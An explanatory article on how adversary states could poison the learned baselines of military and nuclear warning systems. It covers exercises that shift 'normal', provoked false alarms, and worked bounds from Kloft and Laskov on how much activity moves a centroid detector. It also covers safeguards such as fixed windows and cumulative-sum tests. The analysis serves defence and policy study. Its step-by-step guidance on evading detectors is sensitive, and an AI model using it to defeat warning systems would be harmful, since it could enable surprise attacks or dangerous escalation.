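# How adversaries can shape what anomaly-detecting warning systems treat as normal

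## How a warning system learns what is normal

Military warning systems are meant to alert a government to a coming attack while it can still respond. Many of them work by comparing current activity with past activity. Each day, for example, an analyst might count the vehicles parked at a foreign army base, the flights leaving its runway and the radio signals coming from its headquarters. No single count means much. Most days look roughly like the days before, and the analyst's job is to identify the day that is different. To do that, the analyst needs a baseline, which is a record or model of normal activity to compare new activity with.

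Software can do the counting and comparing. In the transcript *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck, who then led both US Northern Command and the US-Canadian air defence command NORAD, gave the example of using machine learning to work out the average number of cars in a parking lot at a location that matters to a competitor, and to monitor it over time. Operators set the parameters. A large enough change triggers an alert, which prompts them to point another sensor, such as an imaging satellite, at the site. VanHerck said his command had been doing this for over a year, that it gave days of notice where older methods gave minutes or hours, and that humans still made all the decisions.

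A warning system learns what is normal mostly from activity that the adversary produces, and the adversary can change that activity on purpose.

### The steps of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector is a system that learns a baseline from data and flags whatever departs from it by more than a set amount, the threshold. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyse one of the simplest designs, which computer-security engineers have used widely to spot intrusions into networks. It works like this:

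1. Collect past observations and write each one as a list of numbers, *x* (so many vehicles, so many flights, so many signals).
2. Model them by taking their average, *c* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*.
3. Score each new observation by its distance from that average, ‖*x* − *c*‖.
4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds the threshold.
5. Retrain: bring the new observations into the average, usually drop some old ones, and start again.

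The detector draws a ball around the average day and raises no alarm for anything inside it. More ambitious designs estimate the whole probability distribution of normal activity, but Kloft and Laskov point out that this takes a great deal of data, and that a detector only needs to determine whether a new observation falls in a region with few observations.

Retraining is the step that matters most for an adversary, but operators cannot leave it out because normal activity changes, such as when a base takes on a new regiment, a runway closes for repairs, or the summer training season begins. Engineers call genuine change in what is normal concept drift, and a detector with a frozen baseline will eventually raise alarms about activity that has become normal. Operators therefore recompute the baseline from a retraining window, the most recent stretch of data. New observations typically enter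 that window unverified. A detector that kept all its data forever would be much harder to manipulate, but it would also adapt poorly to genuine change.

This approach assumes that the data a system trains on and the data it later judges come from the same source, behaving in the same way. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) identifies this assumption in many learning methods. Real sources drift even without an attacker, and an attacker who controls some of the data can break the assumption at will.

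An anomaly detector learns what is normal, rather than what an attack looks like, because there are hardly any attacks to learn from. A spam filter can train on millions of messages marked as spam, but nobody has a comparable archive of states preparing a nuclear strike. Before machine learning, analysts dealt with this by reasoning. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo, who spent 30 years as a strategic warning analyst at the US Department of Defense, describes the "indicator lists" that American agencies began to compile in the late 1940s, which set down the kinds of activity that might precede hostilities. An anomaly detector needs no such list, so it can catch a preparation that no one thought to write down.

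The detector flags unusual activity, which is often not dangerous. For example, a parking lot can fill up because a minister is visiting. Peacetime data give a decent estimate of how often the detector raises false alarms, but with no attacks on record, nobody can measure how many attacks it would miss. Any estimate of misses has to come from simulation, analogy or judgement.

### False alarms, misses and rare events

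The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm. The miss rate is the share of real attacks, or preparations for them, that raise no alarm. For a given detector and dataset, moving the threshold lowers one rate only by raising the other.

Suppose the number of vehicles at a base follows a bell curve, with an average of 120 a day and a standard deviation of 15, and that preparations for an attack would bring in another 60. If the alarm sounds above 155 vehicles, it sounds on about 1% of harmless days and catches about 95% of the days on which preparations are under way. Raising the threshold to 175 cuts false alarms to roughly 1 harmless day in 8,000, but the detector then misses more than a third of the preparation days.

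The first setting sounds excellent until one asks how often an alarm is real. Let preparations be under way on 1 day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, some 27 years, the detector meets one such day and will probably catch it, which counts as 0.95 of a true alarm. It also meets 9,999 harmless days and sounds on 1% of them, which makes about 100 false alarms. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

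0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094,

or fewer than 1 in 100. Nothing has gone wrong with the detector. Real preparations are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary days swamps them. A command that watched a hundred such bases would get about one false alarm a day.

In one respect, this calculation makes the detector look worse than it would be in practice, because preparations usually last for weeks and give it several chances to detect them. Even an alarm that means only a 1% chance of preparations is useful, since it has raised that probability nearly a hundredfold. That is a good reason to look again, though not to mobilise. If a second sensor with the same error rates also raises an alarm, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the probability rises to about 47%. VanHerck's closer look from a satellite follows the same logic. A second sensor works well against glitches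 and coincidences, but not against an adversary that really has driven 60 extra trucks onto the base for show, because it will detect the same trucks.

The choice of threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed threats would do, and in nuclear affairs both can do great harm. Grabo argues that some dangers call for action even at low probability. In her example, a judgement in early December 1941 that Japan had a 10% chance of attacking Pearl Harbor would probably have been enough to disperse the fleet. But she also warns that a large military response to a warning can trigger the pre-emptive strike it was meant to prevent, and that under the threat of nuclear war the fear of provoking a conflict could outweigh the fear of surprise. A government in that position has good reason to want few false alarms, even though reducing them means missing more real threats.

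### Two ways to exploit the detector

Baseline shaping means acting in peacetime so that a watcher's baseline comes to include activity resembling attack preparations, which raises the miss rate. In the example above, suppose regular exercises lift the average from 120 vehicles to 150 and the operators keep the same margin of 35, so the alarm now sounds above 185. Preparations that put 180 vehicles on the base would then trigger it on only about 37% of days, down from 95%. The log of past alarms would look much the same as before. Armies used this method, called conditioning, on human watchers long before there were machine ones, and Grabo lists describing deployments as exercises among the simple ruses that can lull suspicion. As a rule of thumb, she holds that a "massive and sudden" build-up beyond any defensive need carries a high probability of an intention to use it. An adversary can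 weaken that sign by building up and standing down every spring, so that another build-up no longer seems sudden.

A provoked false alarm is an alarm that an adversary deliberately triggers without attacking. It can weaken the response to later alarms even if the baseline doesn't change. Analysts waste time investigating false alarms, and people may start to respond slowly or not at all, which is called alarm fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. How reliably this happens varies. Grabo gives an example from 1940, although nobody created the false alarms deliberately. Hitler kept postponing the attack on Western Europe, so warnings that were correct when issued repeatedly appeared to be false, and neither the French nor the Dutch alerted their forces for the attack on 10 May.

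An adversary who provokes alarms can also shape the baseline if operators tire of the alarms and either raise the threshold or let the detector retrain on the activity that triggered them as harmless.

Computer scientists have a standard way of sorting such attacks. Barreno and colleagues first distinguish attacks that influence the training data ("causative") from those that exploit the detector as it stands ("exploratory"). They then consider whether the attacker wants the detector to miss attacks ("integrity") or raise false alarms ("availability"). Their third distinction, between attacks aimed at one particular input and indiscriminate ones, matters less here.

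| | Aimed at misses | Aimed at false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| **At training time** | Baseline shaping | Teaching a spam filter to block ordinary email |
| **At run time** | Disguising an attack as normal activity | Provoked false alarms |

Baseline shaping is a form of poisoning, the general name for feeding a learning system data chosen to distort what it learns. Barreno and colleagues illustrate poisoning with a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and first sends harmless messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts words and ignores their order cannot tell the two apart. A military exercise can similarly resemble an attack, with the same trucks, fuel and radio traffic but no final order. The spammer's main practical problem is that the filter has to retrain on the decoys before the real campaign starts. Likewise,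 an exercise that the watcher's satellites never recorded does not change the baseline.

Provoked false alarms are harder to classify. Barreno and colleagues found run-time false-alarm attacks on learning systems uncommon, and suspected that attackers who only want to block a service have easier ways to do it. The nearest label in current use is *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*, from a catalogue of attack techniques kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It covers flooding a system with data that multiplies detections and wastes analysts' time. For an adversary planning a real attack, the more important effect is that false alarms can lead a person to switch the system off, so that the attack is missed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes how a user whose spam filter keeps blocking legitimate mail is likely to switch it off and then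 see the spam.

"Misses" and "false alarms" are harder to confuse than "integrity" and "availability", which are best left in the table because specialists disagree on what they mean. Kloft and Laskov class the poisoning of their averaging detector as an integrity attack, but NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the same work under availability in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Huang and colleagues use "availability" for attacks that cause so many misses and false alarms that the system becomes unusable.

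### No break-in required

Both tactics work through a warning system's data, without hacking the computers it runs on. NIST treats attacks of this kind separately from conventional cyberattacks. Kloft and Laskov describe their attacker in terms of file permissions, as someone who cannot "write" to the training data but can "append" to it by sending new data. A state appends to another state's records when it moves its own trucks around its own territory, knowing that satellites will photograph them. Stronger computer security would not stop this, because the state doesn't need access to the other state's computers.

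Cleaning the records would not help much either, since they contain nothing false. The trucks were there, and the analyst who marked the exercise harmless was right. The closest case in machine learning is what NIST calls clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the examples but does not control their labels.

It is less clear how much the adversary must know. Kloft and Laskov assume an attacker who has precise knowledge of the detector at every moment, following the rule in cryptography that security should never depend on keeping the method secret. This assumption only partly fits a state adversary, which has better records of its own activity than any foreign watcher but does not normally know which of that activity the watcher's sensors caught, or where the threshold lies. It may therefore have to guess or display more activity than necessary.

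### Strategic warning and missile-attack warning

All of this applies unevenly to nuclear warning, because the term covers two different jobs. Strategic warning is notice, days to months ahead, that an attack is being prepared. Missile-attack warning is notice, minutes ahead, from infrared satellites and radars that missiles are already in flight. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, traces the division to the Cold War, when American intelligence agencies reserved "warning" for notice given before an attack and left "tactical warning", notice at any time between launch and impact, to the military operators. The labels have since blurred, and some recent definitions that Proctor collects put tactical warning days to weeks ahead, which a Cold War planner would have called strategic.

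Learned baselines matter most in strategic warning, which relies on observing behaviour such as movements, exercises, signals and supplies. A missile launch, by contrast, has a physical signature, a very hot exhaust plume followed by an object on a ballistic path, which engineers can specify in advance without knowing what the adversary did last month. Holding exercises every spring does not change that signature. An adversary can still provoke false alarms, however, because a test launch produces a real plume.

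The two jobs are also connected through how people interpret the warnings they receive. Grabo notes that without strategic warning, people may ignore or misinterpret tactical warning when it comes. Presumably, an ambiguous satellite signal is also easier to believe in a week when the other side's forces already look ready for war.

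## Where learned baselines are used in nuclear and strategic warning

Governments keep most details of nuclear warning secret, so the public evidence consists of official statements, technical papers and inference. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe an American network that by some estimates has more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They think it highly likely that the United States is already building advanced AI into this network, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with the government's nuclear weapons laboratories to test their models. That work is weak evidence, because a language model that helps with laboratory research is very different from a detector that learns what is normal at a missile base.

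Official testimony suggests that AI adoption was still at an earlier stage in March 2025. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who spoke that month of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". The layers of the network also differ greatly in how much of an adversary's routine they could learn.

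### Detecting a launch

According to Saltini and colleagues, engineers calibrate missile-attack warning radars to the signatures of ballistic missiles, and the system generates an alert when the data pass a preset threshold, such as a large heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. Engineers derive these rules from physics, so the adversary's habits do not alter them.

A launch detector needs some model of its background because sunlight and other heat sources can resemble a missile plume. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites work at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy on the radiation sources that cause false alarms in infrared satellites. Most of that background is natural. An adversary's test launches presumably help engineers catalogue its missiles, but repeated tests can't make a plume look like a cloud. At most,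 they can make launches from a particular test range seem routine.

Two things could weaken this protection. First, operators could replace fixed thresholds with learned ones, which would make past activity matter here too. Saltini and colleagues suggest that AI could distinguish normal activity from threats faster than present methods. Second, weapons that do not fly like ballistic missiles are playing a growing role. Richter and Tom point out that cruise missiles and bombers give off weak infrared signatures and follow no predictable ballistic path. Bombers also fly in peacetime, so a watcher has to judge a flight partly by comparing it with earlier ones.

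### Combining the sensors

The next layer merges readings from different sensors into one judgement, a step called fusion. The main American safeguard at this stage is dual phenomenology, a fixed rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must both detect the attack. Saltini and colleagues say this check happens before an alert goes out, while Richter and Tom describe it as a condition for retaliation.

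Chinese researchers have published several designs in which machine learning combines data from different sensors. One design, by researchers whom Richter and Tom link to the Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang, aims to recognize ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. This kind of fusion can reduce noise and keep working when one sensor fails, but a single merged result makes it harder to tell whether two sensors agreed or one of them dominated.

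Richter and Tom conclude that China probably lacks a dual-phenomenology safeguard, although it has both the radars and the satellites for one. They infer this from the direction of published research and the scarcity of Chinese policy discussion about false alarms, and they concede that outsiders cannot be very confident. These designs learn the characteristics of missiles rather than the traffic around a garrison, so fusion matters to baseline shaping mainly because it could weaken a check that people expect to catch other errors.

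### Watching bases and launchers

Exposure is much greater where software monitors what forces do before a launch. *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, by Hersman, Younis and colleagues, contrasts satellites that detect a missile only after launch with AI tools that look for anomalies in patterns of behaviour. Such tools could reveal forces mobilising or fuelling missiles.

Warning software may learn from labelled images what a truck or a missile launcher looks like, and may separately learn how many of them a site normally has and when they move. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, describes image-recognition models that compare new pictures with regularly updated libraries, and says such classifiers could be used to flag irregular troop movements. Parking more trucks at a base changes the usual number of trucks there, which is the baseline that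 matters for warning, without changing how the software recognizes a truck.

The best-documented programme is the Global Information Dominance Experiments, the source of VanHerck's example of counting cars in a parking lot. Defense Daily reported that the US military had held three of them by late July 2021, the third with all 11 of its combatant commands. The experiments used commercially available information alongside military sensors. VanHerck's other examples, which appeared in The Independent, relate more directly to nuclear forces: aircraft parked on a ramp, a submarine about to leave, and a missile about to launch.

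VanHerck's claim of days of warning is mostly about examining more of the available data sooner. In remarks quoted in The War Zone's *The Pentagon Is Experimenting With Using Artificial Intelligence*, he explained that satellites, radars and undersea sensors already supplied the data. The experiment moved it into a shared cloud, where software processed within minutes images that an analyst might never have opened. That gain is real and plausible, but it doesn't establish that the software can tell preparations for an attack from an exercise.

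Military use of AI has spread since then. Saalman reports that in December 2024 the US Department of Defense announced four pilot projects to use generative AI for 15 kinds of task, including command and control. These are general tools, and the announcement is not evidence that anyone has connected a learned baseline to nuclear warning.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US State Department by the research organisation CNA, suggests that AI could watch for new construction, unusual vehicle movements around nuclear facilities, and abnormal concentrations or dispersals of key personnel and equipment. Each of these uses depends on a learned baseline.

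### Analysis for strategic warning

Beyond the sensors, strategic warning depends on analysts who judge whether an attack is coming. People still did most of this work in April 2025, according to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025). The paper found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints. It attributed this to the shortage of data on rare events and the difficulty of modelling individual leaders, some of whom intend to deceive. AI models have improved greatly since then, but they still have very little data on nuclear attacks to learn from.

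The two successes that Balakrishnan and colleagues mention offer little guidance on how often a system would miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Raven Sentry, a US military system, predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan, where insurgents attacked often enough to leave a long record. The company Rhombus Power reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but that is a single case.

They also recommend that the American and British intelligence communities build a suite of models for analysts to compare, and retrain the models continuously while methods for measuring data quality are still being developed. Continuous retraining would keep the models current, but it would also train them on an adversary's recent exercises before anyone had an established way to check how those exercises had affected the data.

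### China and Russia

The US Department of Defense judges that China uses large radars and infrared satellites to detect incoming missiles, so it can launch a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* (2025) links this move towards launching on warning to a stronger incentive to process the data with AI, and describes a continuing debate among Chinese experts about the vulnerabilities that using AI would create.

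Some analysts argue that Chinese planners fear missed attacks more than false alarms. The main evidence is Saalman's 2018 article *Fear of False Negatives*. According to Richter and Tom's summary of the research, 904 Chinese technical writings on AI focused mostly on preventing missed detections, whereas American military analysts had different priorities. A state with a small arsenal has reason to fear missed attacks, because it could lose much of that arsenal in an attack it failed to notice. Richter and Tom add that in 2025 a Chinese military university praised a Rocket Force research director for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

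Still, engineers who write about AI do not set alert thresholds, and the same article by Richter and Tom contains contrary evidence. Chinese military researchers have published several studies on suppressing false alarms. A writer in the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. The 904 writings support a claim about technical priorities up to 2018 and a weaker claim about planners today.

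If the argument is right, operators who fear misses will choose a low threshold, which leaves an adversary less room to hide preparations but produces more false alarms. Provoking even more of them would be extremely dangerous against a state ready to launch before incoming missiles land, because its operators might believe a false alarm.

Less is publicly known about Russia. McDonnell and colleagues report that its defence ministry has been developing AI for early warning and missile defence, and they expect it to use AI to collect and correlate warning data faster. Their research ran from October 2021 to February 2022, so it offers little evidence of what Russia has fielded since. Russian military writers insist on human control of nuclear operations, but questions remain about Perimetr, a retaliation system that reportedly allows some automated steps. Russian officials also worry that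 American space sensors, helped by AI, could track their mobile missiles.

### Who has raised the concern

McDonnell and colleagues come close to describing baseline shaping in a nuclear setting, though they make the relevant points separately. They write that because crises and wars are rare, most training data "will reflect only the competition environment", meaning peacetime rivalry. A system that looks for changes in an adversary's nuclear force movements might therefore give "outsize importance to routine or predictable fluctuations". They also write that an adversary's manipulation of the training data for early-warning systems "could plausibly induce leadership decision escalation".

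The study warns that bad data could alarm a leader into using nuclear weapons. Baseline shaping would do the opposite and keep the system from raising an alarm. The study also doesn't explain how an adversary would manipulate the data, so a reader might easily picture hackers altering files, when exercises in plain view would be enough. The evidence comes from a literature review and two day-long workshops in which experts discussed imaginary nuclear forces of about 2035. The results are hypotheses, and the study describes them that way.

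*Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), by Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley of the US National Defense University, predicts that operators will hesitate to declare an emergency if they have been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy". Both men had worked in or around the American nuclear enterprise, so their judgement deserves some weight, but they cite no test of it. Their historical example is Pearl Harbor, where a radar crew detected the approaching aircraft but headquarters took the planes for friendly bombers. The case illustrates how readily people explain away a warning, even without earlier false alarms to discourage them.

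Kunertova's more recent study, which the Atlantic Council carried out with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, covers military AI in general. It describes adversaries who poison training data through cyber operations or flood a system with inputs that fit no pattern. Baseline shaping requires neither, because the adversary's activity is real and is meant to fit the pattern closely. The study's list of the most likely attacks on military AI, drawn from interviews and a workshop, covers blinding sensors, spreading confusing information, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers, but not running a programme of regular exercises.

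A state could also shape a baseline without planning an attack, while trying to keep its deterrent safe. In a 2018 report, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng of Tsinghua University considered how a state might protect its retaliatory forces from AI-assisted reconnaissance, including American efforts to track mobile launchers. In Saalman's summary, their options included attacking the enemy's detection devices and "strategic deception". Chen and Zhu also warned of more misjudgement and accidental escalation. Launchers that left their garrisons at odd hours to confuse a tracker would also widen the range of movements that the watcher's system treats as normal. A later attack would then be as hard to notice as if the state had shaped the baseline to hide it.

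All of these arguments rest on experience, workshops or general principles, and none of the works measures how far an adversary could move a real warning system's baseline.

### Human review, independent sensors and official pledges

Human review, a commonly proposed safeguard, is much better suited to catching false alarms than baseline shaping. A reviewer usually examines what the software has flagged. When baseline shaping works, the software flags nothing, so the analyst looks at other sites instead. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes another limit on human review, that people may lack the time and autonomy to assess AI recommendations drawn from large volumes of data. Time is less of a problem in strategic warning, where an analyst may have days.

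Another response is to add independent sensors, and Kunertova advises NATO to diversify its early-warning systems. But if software waits for several sensors to agree, it will report fewer real events, a problem that Nuño and Standley say insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome." With the error rates from the earlier parking-lot example, requiring two independent sensors to agree cuts false alarms from 1 in 100 harmless occasions to 1 in 10,000, but also cuts detection from 95% to about 90%.

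Two detectors that learned their baselines during the same months of exercises will tend to miss the same preparations, even if one uses photographs and the other radio signals, so they are not independent. Extra sensors help against baseline shaping only if they pick up something the adversary has not been rehearsing, such as the movement of warheads if its exercises don't include them.

Governments mostly respond by promising human control. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States pledged to keep people involved in every step critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use, and Cotton repeated this in 2025. "Informing" could cover missile-attack warning, but it less plausibly covers the software that selects which of a hundred bases an analyst looks at on a given day.

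In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman notes that a Chinese white paper a year later returned to vaguer language about "relevant weapons systems", and that the United States published no nuclear posture review in 2025. Indian officials have declined to discuss the subject with her. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) links the diplomatic focus on human involvement to the risk of false positives and false negatives, but says the prospect of strategic advantage is likely to lead states to keep expanding their use of AI.

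These pledges address the danger of a machine launching a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that they overshadow the risk that AI elsewhere in the system could give leaders false confidence in their information. A president with full control of the decision could still make it after weeks of reassuring reports about a base where preparations had come to look ordinary.

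## How much activity it takes to move a learned baseline

Computer scientists have worked out exactly how much activity an adversary needs to shift the baseline of a very simple detector, the averaging detector described earlier. It raises an alarm when a new observation lies farther than a radius *r* from the average of past observations. Real warning systems are more complicated, so the numbers below don't describe them, but the model shows which features make a baseline easy or hard to move.

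The analysis began with an oversight by Nelson and his colleagues at Berkeley, who built a detector for email viruses without considering that malicious messages might contaminate its training data, as Nelson recalls in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010). He then studied the averaging detector, first in his 2005 master's thesis and then with Anthony Joseph in 2006. Kloft and Laskov later extended the work to detectors that discard old data. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues still use the averaging detector to introduce the subject in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (2019).

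### Measuring the shift

The detector starts with *n* harmless observations. It recomputes the average after each new one, but leaves out any observation that raised an alarm. The adversary wants to carry out some activity that would currently raise an alarm, and tries to drag the average towards it. Kloft and Laskov measure progress by the relative displacement, *D*, which is the distance the average has moved towards that activity, divided by *r*:

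*D* = (*c*ᵢ − *c*₀) · *a* / *r*

Here *c*₀ is the original average, *c*ᵢ is the average after *i* added observations, and *a* is an arrow of length 1 pointing from *c*₀ towards the activity the adversary wants to hide. If the detector tracks only one number, *D* is the change in the average divided by *r*.

The base in the earlier example averages 120 vehicles a day and the alarm goes off above 155, so *r* is 35. Preparations would put 180 vehicles there, 25 above the alarm line. To hide them, the adversary has to raise the average by 25, which makes *D* = 25/35, or about 0.71.

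The threshold strongly affects this figure. If the operators had set the alarm at 175 vehicles to reduce false alarms, the average would have to rise by only 5, and *D* would be 0.09. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, point out more generally that a tightly fitted ball is harder to move.

The model keeps the radius *r* fixed, as if an engineer had set it by hand. Kloft and Laskov warn that software which recalculated the radius from recent data would give the attacker a second target. An adversary could then increase the radius by making its activity more erratic, without moving the average.

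### How long the detector keeps old data

Suppose first that the adversary supplies every new observation and knows exactly where the alarm line is. The detector discards any observation beyond the line, and one well inside it moves the average only a little. The adversary therefore does best by placing each observation right on the line. Each one shifts the average outwards, and the line moves with it.

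If the detector never drops old data, each observation counts for less than the one before. The first moves the average by *r*/(*n* + 1), the second by *r*/(*n* + 2), and so on. Adding these steps up gives

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*),

so the adversary needs at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) observations. This is the result of Nelson and Joseph, and Kloft and Laskov prove it again by a different route.

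With a fixed window of *n* observations, a new observation always has the same weight, 1/*n*. Each one moves the average by *r*/*n*, and the adversary needs only *nD* of them. For *n* = 100 the two rules compare as follows:

| Displacement *D* | Observations needed, unlimited memory | Observations needed, fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 (the base above) | 104 | 71 |
| 1 | 172 | 100 |
| 2 | 639 | 200 |
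| 3 | 1,909 | 300 |

Keeping all past data protects a baseline strongly against large shifts but only a little against small ones. This is a problem for military warning because preparations for an attack can look a lot like a big exercise and may lie only just beyond the alarm threshold. At the example base, keeping all the data would add about a month to the adversary's effort.

The fixed-window formula is exact only for a detector that makes room for each new observation by removing a copy of the current average. A rolling window, which most people would picture, removes the oldest observation instead. Kloft and Laskov say only that their analysis carries over to it in a similar way. But a rolling window is easier to move, because it first drops quiet days from before the manipulation, which lie further and further behind the current average. If those days were typical, the adversary needs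 about 70 observations to reach *D* = 1 and about 170 to reach *D* = 3.

A more sophisticated rule for dropping data doesn't help much either. Kloft and Laskov tried removing the stored observation most similar to each new one, hoping to keep the data varied. In their simulations, the attack still moved the average at a steady rate. When the detector tracked only a few quantities, the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but when the detector tracked 100, it was faster than against the simple fixed window.

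Retraining less often does slow the adversary down. All the observations that raise no alarm lie within *r* of the current average, so a detector with unlimited memory can move by at most one radius each time it retrains, however many observations the adversary adds. For *T* rounds of retraining, Nelson's bound becomes

*n*[(1 − *D*/*T*)^(−*T*) − 1].

If the detector retrains four times in all, reaching *D* = 1 takes 216 observations instead of 172, and reaching *D* = 3 takes 25,500 instead of 1,909. With three rounds, an adversary cannot reach *D* = 3.

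Each of these protections also makes the detector slower to adapt to genuine change, so Kloft and Laskov suggest a long fixed window as a compromise. At the example base, a 1,000-day window would increase the time an adversary needs from 71 days to 714. That would seriously hinder a criminal, but perhaps not a state that plans years ahead.

The adversary also has to keep up the activity, or act soon after it stops. Once the base returns to normal, ordinary days move the average back toward its earlier level. With a 100-day window, about half the shift disappears in 69 days.

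### When the adversary supplies only part of the data

So far, the adversary has produced every new observation. Suppose instead that it produces a share *v*, and that the rest are harmless and centred on the original average. Measured in radii from that average, the adversary's observations lie at *D* + 1, on the alarm line, and the harmless ones lie at 0 on average. The expected change in *D* with each new observation is then

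[*v*(*D* + 1) + (1 − *v*) × 0 − *D*] / *n* = [*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*] / *n*.

As *D* grows, the harmless observations pull back harder. The two forces balance when *v* = (1 − *v*)*D*, so the expected displacement can never exceed

*D* = *v*/(1 − *v*).

With 10% of the data, the adversary can move the average by at most 0.11 radii. With 50% it can move it by 1, and with 90% by 9. The length of the window affects how quickly the average approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. An adversary that needs a larger displacement will fail on average, however long it persists. (One sentence in the published paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed, but the formulas are right.)

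Rearranging the formula gives the smallest share the adversary needs, *D*/(1 + *D*). For the example base, this is about 42%, or three days a week. At exactly that share, the average would approach its target but never reach it. At 60%, with a 100-day window, the average would reach the target in about 160 days.

This guarantee is much stronger than the one unlimited memory provides, and it offers meaningful protection in computer security. For 20 kinds of attack on a web server, Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need to produce roughly 5% to 15% of the traffic, which could be very expensive on a busy site.

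The limit applies to the expected displacement, so the average can move somewhat further by chance. In a simulation with a window of 100,000 observations, the result was close to the theoretical prediction. Military warning systems would have far smaller windows. With 100 observations and a 50% share, Kloft and Laskov's formula gives a standard deviation of up to about 0.16 around the limit of 1.

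A more questionable assumption is that the detector always accepts harmless observations. But once the ball has moved far enough, some of them fall outside it and raise alarms. The detector discards these, so the adversary supplies a larger share of the remaining observations and the ball moves faster.

Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false alarm rate. If it rises above a set level α, the operators stop the updates and return to an earlier, safe baseline. The limit then becomes

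*D* ≤ [*v* + α(1 − *v*)] / [(1 − *v*)(1 − α)].

With α at 1% and the adversary supplying 10% of the data, this comes to 0.12, hardly more than before.

### Why the limit offers less comfort in military warning

On a public web server, requests from thousands of people unconnected to the attacker limit how far the attacker can move the average. At a missile base, one government orders both the exercises and the quiet days, so its share of the data, *v*, can be close to 100%. As *v* approaches 1, the limit *v*/(1 − *v*) grows without bound, and the detector behaves as in the first case, where 100 observations move a 100-observation window by a full radius.

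The false-alarm remedy fails for the same reason. It works on a network because unrelated users start to trigger alarms as the ball moves away from them. At a base, only the adversary's own units on an ordinary day could trigger those alarms, and the adversary can make ordinary days rare. Barreno and colleagues advise a learner to ignore potentially tainted data as the adversary's control increases, but an analyst who did this at a foreign missile base would have almost no data left.

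Operators could reduce the adversary's share of the data by learning a common baseline from similar bases in several countries. If one state supplied a tenth of the data, it could move the average by only 0.11 radii. But bases differ, so the operators would need a wider radius, which would hide more activity. Very few countries also carry out some of the most important activities, such as moving road-mobile intercontinental missiles, so operators would have little to compare.

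A state also faces practical limits. The first is resources, which the mathematics measures only in observations. At the example base, moving the average by 25 vehicles takes an average of about 47 extra vehicles a day for 71 days, or some 3,400 vehicle-days. An army could probably manage that without much trouble. Keeping extra submarines at sea or bombers in the air for ten weeks would be much harder, because it would use up crews, fuel and maintenance time that the state might need for the attack itself.

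The activity is also visible. Other sensors may detect what the exercises leave out, and neighbouring states may respond to the build-up by raising their own readiness, which is the opposite of what the adversary wants.

The most efficient manipulation looks very odd. The model's ideal adversary places every observation on the alarm line, which only about 1% of ordinary days reach at the example base. If the days were independent, five of them in a row would be a one-in-ten-billion event, and the adversary needs 71. *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) reports a similar trade-off for software that selects which features of the data to use. The most damaging poisoning was often easy to catch with a very simple outlier detector. The study then adds a term to the attacker's objective to make the poisoning harder to detect, so a careful adversary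 would presumably accept slower progress to be less conspicuous.

### Catching a slow drift

A careful adversary might raise its activity a little each day, say by 0.02 standard deviations, when the alarm sounds at 3 standard deviations above the baseline. At the example base, where the standard deviation is 15 vehicles, the daily count would rise by one vehicle every three or four days. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example leaves out random daily variation for now.

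A baseline that averages the previous 30 days lags behind today's activity by an average of 15.5 days, during which activity rises by only 0.31 standard deviations. The gap stays that size for as long as the drift continues, so the alarm never sounds, even after activity has doubled.

A frozen reference is a baseline from an earlier period that the operators don't update. The gap between it and current activity keeps growing, but it triggers the alarm only on day 150, when it reaches 3 standard deviations. An adversary that stopped on day 140 would avoid the alarm in this noise-free example.

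A cumulative-sum test, a method from factory quality control, uses the same frozen reference to better effect. It adds up small excesses over many days instead of judging each day on its own. If *z* is today's distance above the reference in standard deviations, the test keeps a running total *S*:

*S* today = max(0, *S* yesterday + *z* − *k*).

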